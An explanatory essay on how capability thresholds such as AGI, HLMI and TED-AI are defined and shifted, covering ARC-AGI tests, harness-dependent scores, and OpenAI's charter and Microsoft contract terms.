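# How moving capability thresholds distort AI timelines and risk forecasts

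## What a capability threshold specifies

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match human workers depend on what counts as a match. In one survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used two similar-sounding definitions and got median dates of 2047 and 2116 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability. Forecasters predict when AI will cross it, and companies or governments sometimes tie an action to the crossing, such as a stricter safety rule. The best-known threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. Whoever writes a threshold has to choose which work counts, which people the AI is compared with, and how much of the work it must do. They also have to choose how often it must succeed, at what price, with how much human help, and whether one system has to do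 everything. If they leave a choice open, readers make it, usually without noticing. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an "illusion of consensus", in which people share a term and assume they share a goal.

### Five milestones

Three of the five thresholds that recur in forecasts are AGI, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The survey by Grace and colleagues defines HLMI in terms of tasks and full automation of labor in terms of occupations.

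The term "transformative AI" comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wanted a term for AI that changes the world even if it lacks many human abilities. He also gave a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways, one of them about jobs. The term "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI) comes from Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* (2024). Greenblatt wanted a name for the point at which human cognitive labor is obsolete.

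| Milestone | Scope and share | Comparison human | Cost | Human help | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI's charter): AI outperforms people at most valuable work | "Most economically valuable work" | "Humans" | Not stated | "Highly autonomous" | Not stated |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues): machines can do every task better than workers | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than workers | None | Not stated |
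| Full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues): machines could do any occupation better than workers | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than workers | None | Machines may differ by occupation |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky): AI brings on a change like the agricultural or industrial revolution | In the version about jobs, tasks making up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016 | People in those jobs | Similar to employing people | None | Not stated |
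| TED-AI (Greenblatt): AI beats the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Virtually all tasks a person can do remotely | Top experts, using only AI available by January 2023 | At most five times the human cost, at twice the speed | Not stated | Not stated |

These names are used less consistently than a table suggests. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI for a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, at one point applies that older definition to the medians from Grace and colleagues, whose respondents had answered the question about every task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI when it plots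 its dates in *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026).

### The settings one at a time

"Economically valuable work" might cover all paid work, including bricklaying and nursing, or only work a person can do at a computer. It might even cover unpaid work such as raising children. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which. Greenblatt limits the comparison to tasks "doable via remote work", but it's still unclear whether some tasks count. One reader of the *Q1 2026 timelines update* asked whether TED-AI includes visual-spatial tasks, such as designing a mechanical assembly with hundreds of components.

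A threshold's scope also needs a date. Karnofsky's jobs-based definition of transformative AI refers to the work people did in 2016. Without a fixed year, tasks that machines take over can become cheap and stop counting as "economically valuable work", which would then include only what machines can't yet do.

A capability threshold also needs to specify which humans the machine is compared with. Most adults can't remove an appendix, so a machine that does it badly still outperforms "humans" in one sense. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) avoided this ambiguity in a 2019 survey by specifying "the median human paid to do that task". Greenblatt chose top experts and allowed them only the AI systems available by January 2023. The cutoff prevents experts from handing the whole job to a newer AI, which would mean comparing the AI with itself.

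Sarma and colleagues point out that the charter's wording leaves unclear how much work counts as "most" and which tasks qualify. "Most" could mean more than half of all tasks, working hours or wages, and these are different amounts of work. Zhang and colleagues asked about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The choice matters because AI abilities are uneven. If a threshold requires every task, the forecast date depends on the hardest one, whereas a threshold of "most" tasks can be met while AI still fails at nearly half of them.

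"Virtually all" falls in between, and Ajeya Cotra complained in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that people interpret the phrase in hugely different ways. Greenblatt's definition of TED-AI had the same problem. A commenter noted that engineers deep in the computing supply chain know their own operations in detail, and that an AI might need a month of learning on the job to replace them. A handful of such jobs could keep AI from meeting the definition long after it had surpassed people at everything that mattered. Greenblatt conceded that the original definition "does underspecify this" and now excludes narrow, job-specific experience.

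None of the five definitions gives a success rate. "Outperform" could mean doing better on average, or doing better without making mistakes that a competent person would avoid. Forecasters who want a number often use a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success, a rate too low for work such as running a payroll.

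The AI Futures Project uses an 80% rate when it forecasts its Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, cut his estimate of the horizon this milestone requires from three years to one. The milestone itself stayed the same, but someone tracking only the required horizon would have seen it drop by two thirds.

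The charter doesn't mention cost. A system that needs $10,000 of computing to do an hour of bookkeeping might outperform the bookkeeper but replace nobody. HLMI rules this out by requiring machines to be cheaper than workers, but Greenblatt found that a cost rule can exclude AI however capable it is. The first version of TED-AI required AI to cost half as much as a person. Once AI beats the top experts, though, wages should fall and computing prices should rise until employers have little reason to prefer either. Greenblatt's revised rule lets AI cost up to five times as much as a person, and a footnote suggests another fix, holding wages and computing prices to their earlier trends. A commenter objected that people who can do a task for a fifth of the price aren't obsolete. That seems right for the AI's worst tasks, though the same commenter expected such an AI to be far better than humans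 at most others.

The charter does mention autonomy, but "highly" is a matter of degree. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a way to measure it: take away the humans and see how far output falls. In farming it would fall by 100%, because tractors don't plant crops on their own, even though taking away the machines would probably also cut yields by well over 90%. Cotra then marks three points on the scale:

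- Adequacy is the first time machines can keep a sector going at all without people.
- Parity comes when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people.
- Supremacy comes when output would rise if the people left.

Cotra's own milestone for automated AI research is slightly beyond parity. It is met when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed, a figure Cotra calls "pretty arbitrary". Cotra also thinks that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

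"Systems" is the last ambiguous word. A chess engine, a translation model and a coding agent might together do a lot of work that none could do alone. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by asking what machines could do "collectively". The definition of full automation of labor also allows it, since it requires only that someone could build suitable machines for each occupation. OpenAI's "systems" could mean a team of specialists or several copies of one generalist.

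With this many choices open, people can disagree about whether the same model qualifies. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less counted as AGI under the wording of OpenAI's charter. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a profitable vending machine. Running a vending machine is economically valuable work, but the charter doesn't specify whether it belongs to the "most" that AI must master.

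### Existing, being deployed, changing society

Sarma and colleagues explain that even a fully specified ability can have three different arrival dates. The first is when a system with the ability exists anywhere, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people build the ability into widely used products and ways of working. The third is when the effects become measurable in productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics. AI researchers usually forecast the first date and economists the third, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

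Nobody knows how long the gaps will be. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues add that capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI concerns the third stage because it requires a historic transition, while the version about jobs concerns the first because it depends only on what AI can do. Both survey definitions also belong to the first stage, since Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both questions. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment. That requirement would help explain why the forecast date for full automation is so much later, but it wasn't part of the question, though some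 respondents may have assumed it was.

### Work as bundles of tasks

Most of these definitions assume that work can be divided into countable pieces. Labor economists often assume this too, treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks and asking which ones a machine can do. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* argues that this can be more realistic than treating each occupation as a unit, citing secretaries and software engineers as workers whose tasks technology has changed dramatically.

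*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did many routine, rule-following tasks that software can take over. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%, but inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. A forecast that computers would "automate clerks" would not have described either outcome.

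The usual list of tasks is O*NET, a free database of American occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It lists 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with detailed data. The current release, O*NET 31.0, contains 18,838 task statements and links them to about 2,000 broader work activities, many of which recur across occupations. The data come from surveys of workers and, according to the department, sometimes from occupation experts. O*NET rates tasks for importance, relevance and frequency but doesn't give them prices, so anyone who wants to know what a task is worth has to estimate it.

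The O*NET database also covers only one country, and its contents change over time. The current release revised 208 occupations and lists 338 new or reworded tasks for future data collection. Karnofsky's jobs version refers to worldwide work in a single year, and O*NET can't supply data on that.

The task view also makes the survey result harder to explain. If an occupation is only a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so HLMI should come no earlier than full automation of labor. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post about the survey, reports that Katja Grace meant "task" broadly enough to include a whole occupation. Yet respondents' forecasts put HLMI earlier. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of the two questions, so a difference between the groups probably doesn't explain the result. Grace and colleagues say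 they don't know the cause. It may be the wording, or respondents may think of a job as more than its tasks.

### Thresholds that move

People also change thresholds after they start using them. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives two examples of people raising them. Chess became "just tree search" once computers could play it, and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, stopped counting once language models began passing it. Cotra sees pressure to lower thresholds, writing that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down" now that models are fairly general and fairly capable.

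Raising a capability threshold makes the predicted date later, so AI seems to progress more slowly than it does. Lowering the threshold makes the date earlier, and a reader who compares the new forecast with an old one may mistake the difference for faster progress.

A revision can raise one setting of a threshold and lower another, so it isn't always obvious whether the threshold has become harder or easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues call TED-AI a higher bar than HLMI because it compares AI with top experts. It is a higher bar than HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's old wording. Compared with the version Grace and colleagues used, TED-AI is harder because AI must match more skilled people, but easier because it leaves out every task that needs a body.

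## How tests for general intelligence in machines were replaced

People use tests to check whether an AI has crossed a capability threshold, and until a machine passes, they tend to treat passing the test as the same thing as crossing the threshold. Once a machine passes, they have to decide whether it has crossed the threshold or the test was poor, and since 1950 they have usually decided that the test was poor.

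### Conversation, games and jobs

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't do so reliably, the machine passes. Turing substituted this game for the question of whether machines can think, which was hard to define, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the test in 2025, but the achievement barely made the news, according to *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2025).

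Games had already been adopted and dropped as tests by then. Chess was treated as a test of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it mattered much less afterwards. Go, a more complex game, served as a test until AlphaGo defeated the best players between 2015 and 2017. Bennett (2025) explains in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that Deep Blue won by search, which means working through possible sequences of moves within fixed rules. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that estimated which sequences were likely to win. Neither method gave the program any ability outside its game, so the games had measured less than people assumed.

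In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested replacing Turing's conversation test with one based on employment. To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. No AI has fully passed the test, and nothing really replaced it. The idea survives in definitions such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The test is hard to administer. Aguilera Briones finds that economic definitions of AGI can't be used to confirm or rule out AGI without evidence that machines are substituting for human labor.

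### The term "AGI"

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper about nanotechnology and international security. He meant AI that could replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation that needs intelligence. The term didn't spread. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it again in the early 2000s to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose circle made it popular.

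The researchers who took up the term "AGI" wanted a shared name for their goal more than a test for it. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes them as holdouts from the AI winter of the 1990s, a low point for the field, when Goertzel recalls that people thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines was "a nutcase". The AI systems of the time did single jobs, such as filtering spam, and "AGI" gave researchers a name for the opposite. They also expected machines to go well past the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", so they had little reason to mark exactly where it lay.

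### Levels and percentages

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale, Levels of AGI. It rates how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it covers. The performance levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and "competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. Aguilera Briones reports that the scale put leading language models at "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level that matched most earlier ideas of AGI. A reader could therefore cite the same scale to argue that AGI existed or that it didn't.

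DeepMind followed this in March 2026 with a list of ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, metacognition and social cognition. Wu (2026) explains in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that the company proposes to give AI unpublished tests and compare its results with those of a representative sample of people. Existing tests covered five of the ten faculties poorly when DeepMind published the list, so DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle offered $200,000 for new tests of those five.

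*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different set of ten domains. It defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and takes its domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialized job knowledge.

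GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Five domains account for 27 of the 30 points gained: reasoning, mathematics, hearing, vision, and reading and writing. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Because the ten domains are weighted equally, a model that scores zero in that one can't score above 90% overall.

The score is also capped at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already earned all 10 points for mathematics, which covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. In late 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the field, but that ability would add no points on this scale.

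Hendrycks and colleagues specify the abilities but no fixed set of questions, and they invite people to use the best tests available at the time. This makes their definition sturdier than most, because someone can throw out a bad memory test without changing what counts as AGI.

### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are newer than Turing's, but their designers have replaced them more often. François Chollet introduced the first, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system picks up new skills, so doing well at a task it has trained for is little evidence of intelligence. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has a few pairs of colored grids. The solver infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so memorized answers don't help.

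The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best scores were still only about 34% in early 2024, even though developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model, which reasoned at length before answering, passed the nominal human baseline. Three months later ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, launched a harder set of puzzles.

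ARC-AGI-3 replaced static puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players, so trying everything lowers the score. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists later scores for the second and third tests.

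| Test | Task | Launch | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from pairs of grids | 2019 | 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 88% (o3 preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer several interacting rules | March 2025 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn an unfamiliar game | March 2026 | Below 1% (leading models, at launch) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, in its better setup, September 2026) |

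The first test lasted about five years, the second under fifteen months and the third a little over five months. Their low starting scores are partly a product of design and don't simply measure how far AI has left to go. Chollet and colleagues look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so each new version starts where current models are weakest. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch paper, describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target", but the foundation still defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

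The human baselines for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are closer to the performance of a group of people than to that of any one person. ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of both tests. For ARC-AGI-2, this means that at least two people solved each task. Participants got 66% of the test grids they attempted right. For ARC-AGI-3, the baseline on each level is the median number of actions among players who finished it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

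### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model in September 2026, each from a different harness, the software that shows the model each frame of the game and passes back its moves. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. There, it carried forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave the higher score.

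The two headline scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so most of its trouble in the standard harness seems to have been with keeping track of what it had worked out.

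OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

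*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports a score of 95.35% for Sol on the same games. Their harness had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. The score somewhat overstates the model's ability, because they reran the games that went badly with more reasoning and kept the better score. Even so, anyone following only the official results in July 2026 would have thought that AI could barely play the games.

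Bennett writes the result of running AI software as *f₃*(*f₂*(*f₁*)), where *f₁* is the software, *f₂* is the hardware that turns it into behavior, and *f₃* is the environment that determines whether the behavior succeeds. Changing *f₂* or *f₃* can change the result even if the software stays the same. A harness sits between the model and the game in much the same way, so a score never depends on the model alone.

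It isn't obvious which score should count. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI prefers the settings its customers use. The human testers didn't lose their train of thought after each move, which seems a good reason to take the adapter score seriously as a comparison with people. A forecast that AI would "beat ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" could be right or wrong depending on which score is used. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. The best score in the standard harness was 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2.

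Astra's near-perfect score also did not settle whether it was AGI. ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models and a co-author of the ten-domain definition, called the result impressive but no proof in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Astra's other results gave his view some support. Wu cites a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test closer to ordinary office work.

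### Readings under which AGI has already arrived

Not everyone raises the threshold. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that people confuse generality with level of ability. The first large language models, for example, were general but barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. In this view, language gives a model access to other skills, because there is no fixed list of things a person can ask it to do.

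This reading drops most of what other definitions require, including a minimum level of performance and a specific person or group to compare the machine with. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet, and should learn better than people do from less reading. His standard is close to Chollet's and stricter than the Turing test.

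Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several kinds of definition. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the ten-domain score and Chollet's learning efficiency, and was undecided under the economic definitions. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. The verdict that current systems fail on learning efficiency would be much harder to defend after Astra.

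### When replacing a test is justified

The case for replacing ARC-AGI-1, for example, was that it was a poor proxy for general intelligence. Together, the entries to the 2020 competition solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. Competitors also faced the same 100 hidden puzzles from 2020 to 2024 and received about 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about the answers.

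ARC-AGI's popularity created another problem. Four leading companies reported results on it in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so developers had a reason to care about their scores. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that recent models were trained on large quantities of similar puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the colors that ARC uses for each digit, although the prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC. A high score is weaker evidence that a model can handle new kinds of problems if it was trained on similar puzzles.

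The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines meet the definition, in order to keep humans distinct. But people can also revise a test in good faith, as one of Hofstadter's own predictions shows. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without being generally intelligent, so it was reasonable to give up the guess.

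Scientific American supports the same view with a thought experiment in which most people in 1995, shown today's AI, would have called it humanlike. They probably would have, but the only fluent speakers they had met were people, who can also remember last week. They had no reason to add memory to their requirements until a machine could converse fluently but not remember.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offers a less accusing explanation, that people naturally start to dispute a vague destination as they get near it. Travelers heading for "the mountains" can agree on the road for days and still argue about where the mountains begin. *Summits and Goalposts* (2026) quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner making a similar point, that the best systems are now inside a "fuzzy conceptual cloud", past some people's definitions of AGI and well short of others'. If that's right, much of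 the apparent goalpost-moving is people discovering that their definitions had always differed.

One simple way to tell a fair replacement from an excuse is to check whether anyone pointed out the test's flaw before a machine passed it, since an objection made in advance can't be a reaction to the result.

The Turing test does well on this check, since Nilsson proposed a replacement twenty years before GPT-4.5 passed the test. ARC-AGI-1 passes more narrowly. Chollet and colleagues date the start of work on its successor to late 2021, but they wrote that in 2025, after o3's success. ARC Prize's technical report, which they cite for the test's limitations, came out on 6 December 2024, two weeks before ARC Prize announced the o3 result. ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case, because its designers had a preview running by August 2025, when AI was nowhere near solving ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress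 towards AGI* (2026) reports a best AI score of 12.58% in that preview, on games that most human players completed.

The same check applies to people who lower the threshold. Someone who says language models were AGI in 2023 has a stronger case if they argued beforehand that open-ended language ability would be enough.

But the check can be too easy to satisfy. ARC Prize warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, but anyone can attach such a warning to any test, so it should count only if it names the missing ability. The check can also be too strict, because no one can see some flaws until a machine exposes them. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a student with text-only friends who realized, only after thinking about AI companions, that the friendships had included a real but unspoken expectation of meeting if they were ever in the same town.

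*Summits and Goalposts* applies a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to late objections like that one. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe kept adding circles to their model to fit the planets' movements, but the additions predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, Newton's followers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where to look, and astronomers found Neptune there. By analogy, a critic who rejects a passed test should build another one that could prove the critic wrong. ARC Prize built such a test, and the result contradicted its expectation. It had expected AI to need more actions than people even on games the AI could solve, but it later reported that Astra, with the adapter and at maximum reasoning, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

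ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will be a harder case. Faisal reports that it targets an "invention gap", meaning tasks that can't be solved without new ideas. *ARC-AGI-3* had already named "paradigm-shifting innovation" as something machines couldn't do, so the designers raised the objection before Astra's success. Yet they don't count AI's recent mathematical proofs, including the one for the Riemann hypothesis, as inventions, because they say the AI was exhaustively working through problems that people had already formalized. Many people would have called such a proof an invention a year earlier. For the new test to be more than another shift of the threshold, its designers will need to specify, before any model attempts it, what an AI would have to produce for them to call it inventive.

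## How OpenAI's definition changed in its charter, contracts and announcements

From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies needed a test they could both enforce, and they tried more than one. OpenAI described AGI in other ways in public, but it never withdrew its original definition.

### The charter and a looser phrase

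OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that this definition had stayed the same since at least March 2019.

The charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To know whether the promise applies, OpenAI therefore has to forecast when a rival will reach AGI, and that date is probably later if the definition of AGI includes physical work.

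In February 2023 OpenAI used a different phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, prefers this phrase because it's about flexible thinking, as the early AGI researchers intended. He points out that specialized programs could take over every job, one at a time, without any program being general. The economic wording comes from the charter, which is five years older than the 2023 phrase, although Marcus presents it as a later retreat.

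The 2023 phrase is also harder to check. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" The charter also leaves much undefined, but it refers to paid work, which people can observe.

### Five levels without AGI

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a five-level scale of progress. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) lists the levels: chatbots, human-level problem solvers, agents that take actions, AI that can aid invention, and AI that can do the work of an entire organization. Executives reportedly put the company at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

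Goldman noticed that the scale didn't include the term "AGI", which could have meant Level 4, Level 5, or something beyond both. The scale is useful for describing gradual progress, but Microsoft's contract required a yes-or-no answer about whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. OpenAI later said on its website that its board would determine when it had attained AGI. Under the wording Goldman quotes, an AGI system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Willison describes the clause as voiding all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The published wording is narrower, since it excludes AGI but doesn't mention ending Microsoft's rights to earlier models.

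Even under the narrow reading, Microsoft had a lot at stake, because it had invested more than $13 billion and OpenAI alone could decide when the exclusion began. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

A 2023 agreement between the companies apparently added a financial test. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, which Willison quotes from a TechCrunch summary, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This threshold had no connection to any measure of intelligence.

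Marcus objects that by this definition the iPhone achieved AGI long ago, which would follow if $100 billion in profits were enough by itself. But the reported phrase "only when" makes the profits a necessary condition, and the reported wording doesn't show whether the contract also required something else. The test still required judgment, because someone had to decide whether a system could earn the money before it had done so.

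### From an expert panel to a fixed date

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement that would require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Under the announced terms, the panel could reject a declaration, but only after OpenAI had made one. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* overstates the panel's role when it describes the power to declare AGI as moving from OpenAI's board to the panel.

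The agreement also reduced the contractual effects of reaching AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, though other rights would still end when AGI arrived. Six months later, on April 27, 2026, the companies amended the agreement again.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
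| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Where OpenAI can offer its models to software developers | Only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI | On any cloud service |

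As recently as February 2026, the companies had said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. The October announcement had described the process but not the definition.

OpenAI (2026) didn't use the term "AGI" in its April announcement. It said the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

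### The 2026 principles

The day before the amendment, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" but leaves out the charter's definition of AGI. The term appears only once more, in a passage about working with "other AGI efforts".

In the principles, Altman says he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is the closest the principles come to the charter's promise to help a rival. Desmarais points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles* that Altman doesn't mention stepping aside for anyone.

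The charter is still on OpenAI's website, and OpenAI doesn't say in the principles that they replace it, so we can't conclude that it has dropped the promise. Altman promises to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't explain how the two documents fit together. Unlike the charter, the newer principles neither define AGI nor make a commitment that depends on the definition.

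### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He also told reporters that he personally thought "we're there", and that readers could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI.

A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted by Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The answer is odd because OpenAI's mission comes from its charter, which defines AGI in terms of work.

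Brockman was even vaguer about the date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He recalled that OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment that everyone would recognize.

The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) treated Brockman's remarks as a claim that AGI was here. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, stressed that OpenAI had made no official declaration. Both descriptions are fair, so it is hard to score an old prediction that OpenAI would announce AGI by a certain year.

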